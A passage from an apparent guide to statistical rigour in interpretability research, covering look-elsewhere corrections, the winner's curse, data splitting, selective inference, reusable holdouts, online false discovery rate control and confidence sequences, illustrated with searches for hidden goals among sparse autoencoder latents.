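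*False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) describes an exception in which weights can depend on data, as long as the data are independent of the p-values. Roeder and Wasserman take their weights from earlier studies of how diseases run in families. Our researcher could similarly give more weight to goals that scored well on an earlier, separate set of prompts.

### A setting that can be tuned freely

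A researcher steering a model can add a latent's direction at any strength and report the strength that changed the behaviour most. She could apply Bonferroni to a grid of 100 strengths, but the correction would become stricter without limit as the grid became finer, even though strengths of 5.00 and 5.01 have practically the same effect.

Physicists call this problem the look-elsewhere effect. A new particle shows up as an excess of events at its mass, but physicists often don't know the mass beforehand, so they scan a range of masses and look at the largest excess. The usual correction comes from *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010), which builds on work by the statistician Robert Davies.

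Let q be the square of the z-score at each mass. As the mass varies, q traces a smooth curve. If the curve is above a level c anywhere, it either starts above c or crosses c from below at some point. So if N(c) is the expected number of upward crossings when there is no particle,

P(largest q > c) ≤ P(q > c at the start) + N(c)

High crossings are too rare to count in simulations, but low ones aren't, and Davies had worked out how the number falls as the level rises:

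N(c) = N(c₀) × exp(−(c − c₀)/2)

Gross and Vitells simulated 100 experiments with no particle and counted 4.34 crossings of the level 0.5 on average. For a z-score of 5, c is 25 and the formula gives a p-value of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. Estimating this p-value by direct simulation would take about ten million experiments. A z-score of 5 at a mass chosen in advance has a p-value of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, so scanning the range makes a z-score that high about 37 times more likely by chance. At a z-score of 3, the factor is 24.

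When ATLAS, one of the two teams that discovered the Higgs boson, corrected for the range of masses it had searched, the significance of its excess fell from 5.9 to 5.1 standard deviations (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026, *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*).

For steering, the researcher can record how much each strength changes the log-probability of the odd response on each prompt. To simulate a latent with no effect, she flips the signs of all the changes on a random half or so of the prompts, using the same flips at every strength, and counts crossings. If she also gets 4.34, her cutoff for one latent rises from 1.96 to about 3.1. If she tunes the strength separately for each of a million latents, the cutoff rises from 5.45 to about 6.1. For one latent, she could take the cutoff from the largest score in each set of flips, so the formula is mainly useful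 for very small p-values.

Some adjustable settings change the z-score in jumps instead of smoothly. Say she counts a latent as firing only above some threshold and tunes that threshold. Her z-score jumps each time the threshold passes a prompt's activation, so the crossing formula doesn't apply. But 2,000 prompts allow at most 1,999 different splits, so she can correct for those with Bonferroni or a permutation test instead. She can correct for the choice of layer in the same way, since trying every layer of a 32-layer model multiplies the chance of a false discovery by at most 32.

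*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) warns that accurate p-values at every point aren't enough to justify the formula, because it also depends on how the scores vary together along the curve. Grosso and colleagues describe an alternative that doesn't require smoothness. The researcher averages the e-values for all the strengths, using weights she fixed in advance, and needs no further correction.

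### When the smoothness assumptions fail

Brain researchers use a three-dimensional version of the same idea, called random field theory. They treat a map of test statistics as a smooth random function and calculate how high its peaks would be by chance. With further assumptions, they can also predict how large clusters of neighbouring voxels above an initial threshold would be by chance.

In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) used brain scans of 499 healthy people at rest to run 3 million group analyses of tasks that nobody had performed. About 5 per cent of the analyses should have given a false positive. The rate was lower than that for tests of single voxels, but often higher for tests of clusters. In an earlier version of the study, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), the rate reached 60 per cent with an initial threshold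 of p = 0.01, but was much closer to 5 per cent with a threshold of 0.001.

The cluster tests assume that the correlation between voxels falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve, and that the map is equally smooth everywhere. In the real scans, the correlation had a much longer tail and the smoothness varied, so large clusters occurred by chance more often than the theory predicted. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* replies that the failure at low thresholds was already well known and consistent with the theory, which relies on approximations there. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) estimate in *Cluster failure revisited* that at least 10 per cent of 23,000 published studies used the low threshold.

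Permutation tests gave the right error rate when comparing two groups. They sometimes failed with a single group, where the test flips signs at random and so assumes that chance variation is symmetric. The sign flips in the steering example rely on the same assumption.

### Why latents can't be scanned like masses

The numbering of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so the researcher can't treat a latent's number as a position and count crossings along the list. Latents 5,000 and 5,001 are usually unrelated, so the score jumps from one to the next.

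Suppose the million latents are 1,000 latents copied 1,000 times each. If the copies are next to each other in the list, the score crosses the level 0.5 about 250 times, and the formula gives a chance of about 0.01 per cent that a z-score exceeds 5.45. If the copies are scattered at random, the score crosses that level about 250,000 times, and the formula gives 11 per cent. The true chance is 0.005 per cent in both cases, because the order of the list can't affect the highest score.

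Directions have a natural geometry, because projections onto nearby directions are similar. But that geometry has thousands of dimensions, and sorting the latents into a single line would lose most of it.

### Searches that nobody delimited

All these methods require the researcher to say what she might have tested. She often can't do this in an adaptive search, where each result suggests what to try next.

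*Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* (2021) re-examined a claim of a new particle with a mass of around 151 GeV. The original paper had multiplied its p-value by 5 to allow for the range of masses, but the critics calculated that the factor should have been about 12. They couldn't correct for the choice of datasets and tests, because they didn't know what the original team had planned or what it would have done if the data had looked different. Weighting the hypotheses after seeing the data doesn't help, since a researcher can always draw up a short list that includes the winning hypothesis.

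A researcher can still learn something about her own judgement if she plans ahead. Grosso and colleagues describe a 1960s program called GAME, which hid a physicist's real histogram among 100 simulated ones that contained no particle. The first physicist to use it picked out two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed his own. A researcher could mix her real list of top latents with 19 lists from shuffled labels, then ask a colleague who hasn't seen any of them which one suggests a hidden goal. If the labels are exchangeable and no latent is related to the behaviour, the colleague has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real list. A correct pick is evidence that some latent on the real list is related to the behaviour, but not that any particular one is.

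Once a researcher has looked freely at the data, no correction can bound the error of her search. She has to write down the one hypothesis she ended up with and test it on confirmation data, where the number of ideas she tried earlier no longer matters.

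## Can a latent be tested on the data that picked it?

An ordinary test isn't valid on the data used to pick the latent, because the researcher picked it for scoring well on that data. She can hold back some prompts when picking the latent and test it on those, or use every prompt for both steps and adjust the test for how she picked it.

### The winner's curse

Suppose she searches half of her 2,000 prompts, 500 odd and 500 normal, for latents that are more active on the odd ones. If all million latents are independent noise, the best one scores about 4.9 on average. The standard error with 500 prompts per group is 0.063 standard deviations, so the apparent effect is

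4.9 × 0.063 ≈ 0.31 standard deviations

On new prompts, the same latent's difference averages zero. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Testing a latent on the same data used to pick it can make noise look significant. An ordinary one-sided test gives this noise latent a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Reusing the data also exaggerates real effects, and a stricter cutoff doesn't fix that. In the earlier example, 200 latents have a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Those that pass Bonferroni on all 2,000 prompts have an average measured difference of about 0.27, because a latent with a true difference of 0.2 needs some luck to pass.

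Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated how often an ordinary 90 per cent confidence interval contains the winning candidate's true value. The interval contained it less than 1 per cent of the time when no candidate had a real effect, 78 per cent with a medium signal and 89 per cent with a strong one. Selection has little effect on how often the interval is right when the signal is strong, because the same candidate wins in nearly every sample.

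### Holding back half the prompts

With data splitting, the correction covers only the latents the researcher carries from the selection data to the confirmation data. If she carries 20 forward, the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.05/20 = 0.0025 instead of 5 × 10⁻⁸. She should fix the split in advance, because trying several splits until one gives a good result is another search.

Splitting the prompts reduces power. With all 2,000 prompts, Bonferroni over all million latents would detect a latent with a real difference of 0.28 standard deviations 80 per cent of the time. The table shows the power if she splits the prompts in half, assuming that the other latents are independent noise and the tests are two-sided.

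| Latents carried forward | Chance the real one is among them | Cutoff for z on confirmation data | Chance it then passes | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1.96 | 99% | 30% |
| 20 | 57% | 3.02 | 92% | 53% |
| 100 | 71% | 3.48 | 83% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 4.06 | 65% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 4.56 | 45% | 44% |

Splitting the data never does better than about 60 per cent here. In the example with 200 real differences, it finds about 17 at best, compared with 33 for Bonferroni on all the prompts, because halving the sample loses more power than the looser cutoff restores.

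So if her hypotheses are a fixed list of latents, she should correct for the whole list and skip the split. Splitting is worthwhile when she can't say what she might have tested, or when she can easily get more prompts. If she searches all 2,000 prompts, then tests the top 20 latents on 2,000 new prompts, her overall chance rises to about 98 per cent.

Confirmation data also give an unbiased estimate of the effect's size, as long as the researcher reports it whether or not the latent passes. If she reports only the latents that pass, the reported effects will again be somewhat exaggerated on average.

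### Adjusting for how the latent won

Conditional selective inference uses all the prompts both to pick a latent and to test it. William Fithian, Dennis Sun and Jonathan Taylor set out its aim in 2014, which is that an idle latent should pass the test in at most 5 per cent of the searches that would have picked it.

Neufeld and colleagues give the calculation for a winner. Suppose the scores are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the runner-up scored l. The winner must have scored above l, so its score follows a normal distribution with everything below l cut off. If the winner is idle, the probability of a score of at least z is

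p = P(Z > z) / P(Z > l)

where Z is a standard normal variable. For a winner at 4.9 and a runner-up at 4.7, this is

4.8 × 10⁻⁷ / 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.37

so the score of 4.9 is unremarkable for a winner. To pass at 5 per cent, it would have had to reach 5.28, which is close to the one-sided Bonferroni cutoff of 5.33.

The method has little power when the top scores are close. Suppose two unrelated latents both have real effects and score 8.0 and 7.9. Both pass a Bonferroni correction, but the winner's conditional p-value is 0.45, because it is computed given that the winner scored above 7.9, and 8.0 is only slightly higher.

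Confidence intervals have the same problem. With scores of 4.9 and 4.7, the ordinary 90 per cent interval for the winner's true average score runs from 3.3 to 6.5, while the conditional interval runs from about −10 to 5.9. In 2021, Kivaranovic and Leeb proved that the expected width of such conditional intervals is infinite. Adding a little random noise to the scores before choosing the winner makes the expected width finite. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues with regression trees, this method gave narrower intervals than splitting the data did, for the same quality of selection.

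The researcher has to write down her selection rule exactly, because l depends on it. Suppose a latent scores 5.3. If her rule was to take the best of all million latents and the runner-up scored 4.7, the p-value is 0.04. If her rule was to take the best of the 1,000 latents with motive-like descriptions and the runner-up scored 3.3, the p-value is 0.0001. If she settles on the rule after seeing the scores, she can pick the one that gives the smaller p-value.

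Each selection rule also needs its own mathematics. In 2016, Jason Lee and colleagues worked out the limits for latents chosen by the lasso, assuming normally distributed data. Nobody can work out such limits for a latent that a researcher chose by reading some descriptions and following an idea. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their opening example, a pair of latents that affect whether a model answers "Turkish". They label the example post hoc because they wrote the rule that picked it after seeing their overall results.

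Fithian, Sun and Taylor also proposed a compromise called data carving. The researcher picks a latent using half the prompts, as in splitting, but tests it on all of them, adjusting for the selection. This is strictly more powerful than splitting, though little software exists for it.

Bonferroni limits false discoveries among a million fixed latents, but its intervals can be unreliable when the search picks the wrong latent. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a search in which one candidate had a true average score of 4 and the rest had zero. Bonferroni's 90 per cent intervals contained the winner's true value 98 per cent of the time overall, but only 81 per cent of the time when the wrong candidate won. Neufeld and colleagues therefore think the guarantee should hold for each possible winner separately. This conditional guarantee matters if a researcher plans to act on the size of one latent's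 effect. If she mainly wants to avoid reporting a goal the network doesn't have, Bonferroni's overall error rate seems enough.

### Covering every possible choice

In 2013, Richard Berk and colleagues proposed making the confidence intervals wide enough to hold for every candidate at once. The guarantee then covers whichever candidate the researcher picks, without her having to state how she chose it.

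For a million latents and 2,000 prompts, Bonferroni does this with intervals that extend 5.45 standard errors, or 0.24 standard deviations, on each side of the estimate. An interval for one latent named in advance extends only 0.09 standard deviations on each side. If she splits the prompts and carries 20 latents forward, the intervals extend 0.19. Splitting gives narrower intervals than correcting for all million latents as long as she carries forward fewer than about 430.

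Berk and colleagues were mainly concerned with regression, where the number of candidates grows quickly. A latent's coefficient depends on which other latents are in the model, so 20 latents produce

20 × 2¹⁹ ≈ 10.5 million

different coefficients. All of them are combinations of the same 20 columns, so Scheffé's method covers them with a cutoff of 5.6. A researcher could then add and drop latents until she liked the model, and the intervals for its coefficients would still hold.

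Carlson relies on the same idea to test every latent of an existing SAE at once, without splitting the data for the tests themselves. The researcher has few decisions to make, and she can register the main one, the choice of SAE, before she starts. The guarantee doesn't cover anything outside that list of latents, such as a new combination she thinks of while reading the results.

### Splitting each score instead

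Data thinning divides the information in each measurement rather than the set of prompts. Suppose a latent's score z has a standard deviation of 1. The researcher draws a random number ζ from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/4, and computes

z_select = z/2 + ζ
z_confirm = z/2 − ζ

The shared term z/2 adds 1/4 to the covariance of the two parts and ζ subtracts 1/4, so the parts are independent. She can pick latents using the first part and test them with the second. Each part has half the mean and half the variance of z, so she has exactly the same power as if she had split the prompts in half. But she can also thin when she doesn't have the prompts, for example if another team has published only one score per latent.

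Thinning depends heavily on knowing how the scores vary. If her prompts come from templates and the true standard error is 2.6 times what she assumed, ζ is too small, and the two parts have a correlation of about 0.74. If the latents are correlated, the noise must be too. She can approximate this by drawing one random number per prompt, as in Carlson's bootstrap.

A yes-or-no variable, such as whether a latent fired, can't be thinned. It can be split by data fission instead, which allows the two parts to be dependent and tests the second given the first. For example, she could flip each label (odd or normal) with 20 per cent probability, choose latents using the noisy labels, and then test the real labels given the noisy ones. Working out that conditional distribution is often difficult, and standard software doesn't do it.

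These methods are most useful when a researcher has no labels. Suppose she sorts her prompts into two clusters by their activations and then tests which latents differ between the clusters. Some must differ, because they determined the clusters. Holding back some prompts doesn't help, because she has to assign them to clusters using the same activations she then tests.

Neufeld and colleagues tried several remedies for the equivalent problem in biology on 1,000 blood cells of a single type. After thinning, the p-values were still somewhat too small, probably because the data didn't fit the assumed distribution. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) adjusts for clustering in the space learned by a neural network, but only if the network is fixed. If the network was trained on the same data, its training is part of the selection, and adjusting for that is an open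 problem.

### When the SAE has seen the text

The same question comes up when an SAE was trained on the prompts the researcher wants to test. This is less serious if the training ignored her labels, because a permutation test of whether the text is related to the labels is still valid. Choosing the SAE's size by how well it predicts the labels breaks that condition. A latent may also have fitted quirks of particular training texts that new text won't share.

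The safest approach is to split the data three ways. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) divides 1,200 text sequences into 720 for training the SAE, 240 for scoring its latents and 240 for testing the effects of intervening on them. It selects the top 150 latents for each model and layer, and doesn't count their high selection scores as a finding, because the pipeline guarantees them.

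The held-out sets were also too small to test interventions on some latents. The 12 that at first ranked as most selective responded to tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text. A score of 1.96 in the right direction counts as support, but about four out of 150 latents with no effect would reach that score by chance.

### Testing the description as well

The researcher also chooses a latent's description after looking at the data. EleutherAI, a research group, treats a description as a classifier that predicts where the latent fires. If a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word stop" is too broad. Descriptions based only on the strongest examples tend to be too narrow, such as "articles about Napoleon" for a latent that responds to European leaders in general. The description will fit the texts the researcher used to write it, so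 she has to check it on others.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, built a pipeline called HypotheSAEs that tests the description itself on held-out data:

1. It trains an SAE on numerical summaries of the training texts.
2. It uses the lasso to pick the 20 latents that best predict an outcome, such as a restaurant review's star rating.
3. GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate a latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and writes three descriptions of the difference. The pipeline keeps the one that best predicts the latent's activity on 200 texts.
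4. A smaller model marks each held-out text for whether it fits each of the 20 descriptions, and a regression tests whether those marks predict the outcome.

| Outcome to predict | Latents in the SAE | Training examples | Held-out examples | Significant hypotheses (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two headlines got more clicks | 288 | 8,800 | 4,400 | 15 |
| A restaurant review's rating | 1,024 | 200,000 | 10,000 | 15 |
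| A US congressional speaker's party | 4,096 | 114,000 | 12,000 | 15 |

The cutoff was 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Although the largest SAE had 4,096 latents, 20 is the right number to correct for because the held-out texts played no part in choosing the hypotheses. With valid p-values, at most 0.15 of the 60 hypotheses should pass by chance on average, so almost all of the 45 that passed are probably real associations. Three competing methods each produced 20 to 24 hypotheses that passed.

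The other 15 may still be true. The regression includes all 20 descriptions at once, so a true hypothesis can fail because another one means nearly the same thing.

Testing the description makes a difference. Movva and colleagues wrote ten descriptions for each of 20 latents in the restaurant data. The best-fitting descriptions explained 76 per cent of the variance in held-out ratings, and the worst-fitting explained 61 per cent.

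They also prove a limit on how much of a latent's effect its description can lose. Let S be the absolute difference in average outcome between texts where the latent fires and texts where it doesn't. For an outcome between 0 and 1, the difference between texts that match the description and texts that don't is at least S − δ, where δ is small if the description closely matches the latent. But if the description's precision and recall are both 80 per cent, δ is at least 0.2. The significant headline hypotheses had differences of 0.09 to 0.26, so the theorem would guarantee nothing for most effects of that size, and the evidence for them comes from the held-out test.

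### Leaks between the halves

Splitting the data works only if the halves are independent, and they aren't if they share templates. In the earlier example, there are 100 templates, and prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.3. If the researcher puts ten prompts from each template in each half, the same chance differences between templates appear in both halves. By direct calculation, the best of a million idle latents scores about 9.4 on the selection half and about 7.6 on the confirmation half, which she would mistake for an overwhelming replication.

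Movva and colleagues found a similar leak in the headline data. They assigned each experiment to one side of the split, but the website had reused some headlines in several experiments, so they also made sure that no headline appeared on both sides. They cut the long speeches into chunks, kept all the chunks of a speech on the same side, and used only one chunk per speech for the final test.

Even if each speech stays in one half of the data, its speaker can appear in both. Peng and colleagues list "North Dakota or its communities" among the concepts an SAE learned from these speeches. The state had three members of Congress at the time, all Democrats. If they speak in both halves, a link between that latent and the party will replicate even though it is based on only three people.

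A clean split doesn't correct for real differences between odd and normal prompts, such as length, because those differences will replicate in the held-out data. Researchers can control for them when selecting latents, a step that *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adds to HypotheSAEs. Guo and colleagues instead compare only prompts with the same task, answer and length. They choose latents on 7,063 prompts and measure the latents' effects on 1,755 others.

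To stop templates from leaking between the halves, she has to assign each template, with all its prompts, to one half and compare template averages. With 25 odd and 25 normal templates in the confirmation half, the smallest difference she can reliably detect in a single latent is nearly 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 if all the prompts were unrelated. Doubling the number of prompts per template would lower the nearly 0.5 figure by only about 3 per cent, while spreading the same 2,000 prompts over 200 templates would lower it by about 26 per cent.

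## What if each test depends on the results of earlier ones?

A test remains valid in an adaptive search if its data did not influence the choice of hypothesis. Confirmation data meet this condition the first time a researcher uses them. After that, every result she sees can influence which hypothesis she tests next, so the data gradually become selection data. To keep her tests valid, she can collect new prompts for each hypothesis, limit what she learns from the old ones, or fix a large family of hypotheses in advance and choose freely within it.

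### How confirmation data wear out

Suppose the researcher has 2,000 confirmation prompts, half odd and half normal, and 500 classifiers whose guesses are each decided by a coin toss. She scores every classifier on these prompts and reverses the guesses of any that got fewer than half right. She then takes a majority vote of all 500 on each prompt and scores the vote on the same prompts.

A coin-tossing classifier's accuracy on n prompts has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 1.1 percentage points here. After the reversals, every classifier scores at least 50 per cent, and the average excess is

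√(2/π) × 1/(2√n) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

On any one prompt, then, each classifier is right with a probability of about 50.9 per cent. Count a right vote as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The 500 votes add up to about 8.9 on average, with a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4. The majority is right if the total is above zero, which has a probability of

Φ(8.9/22.4) = Φ(0.40) ≈ 65.5 per cent

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For k classifiers and n prompts, the formula is Φ(√(2k/(πn))). On new prompts, the vote is still right only half the time.

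| Coin-tossing classifiers scored | Accuracy of the vote on the confirmation prompts | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.2% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 57.1% | 6.3 |
| 500 | 65.5% | 13.9 |
| 2,000 | 78.8% | 25.7 |

*The Ladder* (2015), a paper on machine-learning competitions, tested this "boosting attack" on a simulated leaderboard. The final submission beat chance on the 4,000 labels used for the public scores but not on the other 8,000.

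A researcher wouldn't do this on purpose, but keeping every change to a probe that raises its held-out accuracy is a slower version of it. The same thing can happen with latents. If she adds up 500 independent idle latents, reversing the sign of those that were lower on the odd confirmation prompts, the total will have a z-score of about 17.8 on those prompts.

Correcting for the 501 tests she ran doesn't help, because the Bonferroni cutoff for z is then 3.89 and the vote easily passes it. The first 500 results determined which vote she built, so she would have to count all 2⁵⁰⁰ votes she might have built. That correction would require an accuracy of about 79 per cent, so 65.5 per cent would not be significant.

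### Learning less from each answer

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) generalizes this count. If everything a researcher has learned from the confirmation data fits into k bits, those data can have led her to at most 2ᵏ different next steps, so she can correct for 2ᵏ possibilities. The correction is milder when she receives fewer bits.

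Suppose a program holds the confirmation labels and tells a researcher only whether each hypothesis passes. Until one passes, there is only one possible history of results. She can therefore test up to 1,000 hypotheses, choosing each after seeing the last result, and an ordinary Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests will cover everything up to the first pass. The number of possible histories grows with each pass, because the pass could have come at many different points. The table shows the cutoff if she plans up to 1,000 tests and stops after a fixed number of passes.

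| Passes before she stops | Hypotheses she might have tested | Cutoff for z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.06 |
| 2 | 500,500 | 5.33 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 6.30 |
| 5 | 8.3 × 10¹² | 7.80 |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10²³ | 10.4 |

SparseValidate, one of the two methods that Dwork and colleagues propose, relies on this argument. It works for any question with a yes-or-no answer, including whether a search on the holdout picks roughly the same latents as a search on the training data. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also proposes releasing only yes-or-no answers, for researchers who have explored one dataset freely and want to confirm their findings on another before they publish.

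Sometimes the researcher needs a number, such as a probe's accuracy. The other method, Thresholdout, uses a training set that she can study freely and a holdout that only the program can read:

1. She submits a function that gives each prompt a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the probe classifies it correctly and 0 otherwise.
2. The program compares the function's average on the training set with its average on the holdout.
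3. If the averages differ by less than a slightly randomised tolerance, the program only confirms that they agree.
4. If they differ by more, it returns an estimate with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means that changing any single prompt in the holdout would hardly change the probability of any answer. The researcher can therefore learn about prompts in general but very little about the quirks of the ones in the holdout. In the coin-tossing example, suppose the training set also has 2,000 prompts and the tolerance is five percentage points. Without the noise, only about one classifier in 640 would have training and holdout scores that differ by that much. For nearly all the others, she wouldn't find out whether they scored above or below 50 per cent on the holdout, so she couldn't tell which ones to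 reverse.

With n prompts in the holdout, Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of times the researcher overfits grows no faster than n². This limit leaves out constant factors, so 2,000 prompts don't guarantee that she can overfit 4 million times. Dwork and colleagues also cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can answer a number of such questions that grows faster than n² when they come from an adversary who knows the true distribution.

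The budget would run out quickly if she trained unrestricted probes. They would fit all 2,000 training prompts perfectly, so nearly every probe's training accuracy would differ enough from its holdout accuracy to use one unit of the budget. The guarantee also assumes independent prompts, so if prompts shared templates, she would have to count templates rather than prompts.

### An error budget that refills

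Online procedures, unlike Benjamini–Hochberg, can control the false discovery rate (FDR) when the researcher has to decide on each hypothesis before seeing the next. Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced the idea in 2008 as alpha-investing. The researcher starts with an error budget, uses some of it on every test and regains some with every discovery.

LORD, a later version by Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari, sets the cutoff for test t at

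α_t = γ_t × W₀ + (α − W₀) × (sum of γ_(t−τ) over all earlier discoveries)

Here α is the target FDR, W₀ is the starting budget and τ is the position of an earlier discovery. The numbers γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on shrink gradually and add up to at most 1. The first term spreads the starting budget over an endless series of tests, and the second does the same with the reward from each discovery.

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) illustrates the rule with five made-up p-values, a target of 5 per cent and a starting budget of 0.5 per cent.

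| Test | p-value | LORD cutoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Discovery |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.00247 | None |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Discovery |
| 4 | 0.325 | 0.00290 | None |
| 5 | 0.138 | 0.00093 | None |

The cutoff rises after each discovery and then falls. If the first 99 tests find nothing, the hundredth has a cutoff of about 0.000002, but a single discovery at test 99 would raise it to 0.0024.

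The basic guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. After R discoveries, the cutoffs so far add up to at most W₀ + (α − W₀) × R, which is never more than α × max(R, 1). If a null hypothesis is true and its p-value is valid given everything that came before, it produces a false discovery with a probability of at most its cutoff. So if V is the number of false discoveries,

average of V ≤ α × average of max(R, 1)

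This limits a ratio of two averages, which is close but not identical to the FDR. Javanmard and Montanari proved the limit for the FDR itself under the stronger assumption that the p-values of true nulls are independent of all the others.

SAFFRON, which Aaditya Ramdas and colleagues published in 2018, uses the error budget more efficiently when many of the tested effects are real. It subtracts from the budget only for tests with p-values above a preset level. If that level is 0.5, it subtracts twice the significance level of each such test. True nulls have p-values above 0.5 half the time, so on average they use up their full significance level, while real effects rarely have p-values that high and use almost none of the budget.

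Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, a tenth of them real, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Testing each at 0.05 without correction found 64 per cent of the real effects, but 41 per cent of the discoveries were false. LORD found 29 per cent of the real effects, with an FDR of 1.1 per cent. Direct calculation from the same p-value distributions gives about 40 per cent for Benjamini–Hochberg, applied to all the p-values at once, and about 20 per cent for Bonferroni. Deciding on each hypothesis immediately therefore loses roughly a quarter of the discoveries that Benjamini–Hochberg would make.

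A researcher can also abuse the refill by testing a series of obvious hypotheses, such as that a latent for Python code fires on Python code, and spending the budget each success earns on speculative claims about hidden goals. The FDR over the whole series may stay below 5 per cent even if every claim about a goal is false, so she should keep a separate budget for the claims she cares about.

### Valid given the past

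The proof requires each p-value to be valid given everything that came before, a condition that is easy to overlook. In the coin-tossing example, the vote's p-value is below 10⁻⁴⁰, so no error budget would keep it from counting as significant.

Reusing prompts can break the condition even when the researcher does nothing so elaborate. Suppose an idle latent scores 4.0 by chance, and she reports it under LORD. She then uses the same prompts to test a neighbouring latent, which is also idle and whose score has a correlation of 0.9 with the first. The new cutoff of 0.00247 corresponds to a z-score of about 3.03. Given the first result, the neighbour's score averages 3.6, so it passes about 90 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 0.25 per cent that new prompts would give.

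Sargsyan's system avoids this problem by testing each hypothesis on validation data that no earlier test has used, but this leaves a smaller sample for each test. If the researcher divides 2,000 confirmation prompts among 20 hypotheses and applies Bonferroni, she can reliably detect only differences of about 0.77 standard deviations or more, compared with 0.17 if she had named all 20 in advance and tested each on every prompt. A reusable holdout keeps more of the sample but adds noise. If odd behaviour is common enough, collecting new prompts is better than either method.

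Each p-value must also be valid on its own. Sargsyan tested five proposed improvements to a classifier of wines. A t-test that treated overlapping portions of the data as independent gave three of them p-values below 0.0001, small enough to pass even LORD. A permutation test on separate data gave p-values between 0.125 and 1, and none passed. At least one of the three, rescaling the features, does help on this dataset, so the permutation test missed a real effect in a small sample. On a larger artificial dataset, with about 720 held-out examples per hypothesis, the same pipeline found all three real improvements and neither of the two fake ones.

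### Comparing two models with separate prompts

In May 2026, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of separation to a search for unexpected changes in a language model. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* compares a model before and after a change such as fine-tuning:

1. It groups prompts by topic and splits each group into prompts for proposing hypotheses and prompts for testing them.
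2. GPT-5 reads about 20 pairs of responses from the first part and describes how the two models differ.
3. Another language model reads the description and a single response to a test prompt, without knowing which model wrote it, and scores how well it fits each model.
4. A rank test checks whether the scores separate the two models, and Benjamini–Hochberg at 5 per cent corrects for the number of descriptions.

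Pope and colleagues checked whether the pipeline could recover a known difference by instructing a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Hindu, a narcissist or someone who wants power. They tried each of 36 personas four times, using prompts about the other 35. On average, 34.6 of the 35 resulting descriptions passed the test. At least one description matched the persona in every run, and an average of 65 per cent of the prompt groups produced a match.

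Counting one match out of 35 as a success is lenient, and individual personas differed widely from the average. The persona opposed to LGBTQ rights appeared in only 10 per cent of the prompt groups, perhaps because the model was less willing to play it, while the one that wanted to influence the world appeared in 88 per cent. Another language model judged the matches. It agreed with one human rater 83 per cent of the time and with a second 77 per cent of the time, and the two raters agreed with each other 77 per cent of the time.

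We can't tell from these runs how often the pipeline reports a difference that doesn't exist, because every run had a real difference to find. The closest test compared Llama 2 with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 descriptions passed in any of three runs. This is reassuring, but it isn't certain that the two models behave identically on those prompts.

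The pipeline can also be adaptive. To avoid repetition, it can summarise the themes found so far and request different ones. This summary is needed before Benjamini–Hochberg can be applied, so the pipeline uses SAFFRON to select the findings to include, a choice explained in an appendix. SAFFRON only guides the search, and the published results use Benjamini–Hochberg. With one description per prompt group, guiding the search this way shouldn't invalidate later tests, since each uses prompts that no earlier test has used. If the pipeline tested several descriptions of one group on the same prompts, the problem of reuse would return.

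### Watching a test as it runs

A researcher can use earlier results to decide when to stop as well as what to test. Suppose a latent has no effect, and she tests it after every 100 prompts and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. She will get a false positive within 2,000 prompts about 25 per cent of the time.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with a probability of at least 95 per cent, so she can look as often as she likes and stop whenever she likes. Asiaee gives a simple construction for results between 0 and 1. It assigns an error rate of

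δ_n = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

to the interval at sample size n, and these rates add up to 0.05 over all sample sizes. The interval then extends √(log(2/δ_n)/(2n)) on each side of the average. After 2,000 results, this is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a similar interval that is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance.

In July 2026, Asiaee applied confidence sequences to claims that certain sets of components in GPT-2 small, called circuits, carry out particular tasks. Asiaee corrupted each prompt, restored the circuit's activations from the original prompt and measured how much of the correct behaviour returned. Restoring a circuit of 13 attention heads, which move information between tokens, brought back about 97 per cent. Establishing that the true average was at least 90 per cent took 1,875 prompts with the simple sequence and 102 with the betting method that Asiaee recommends.

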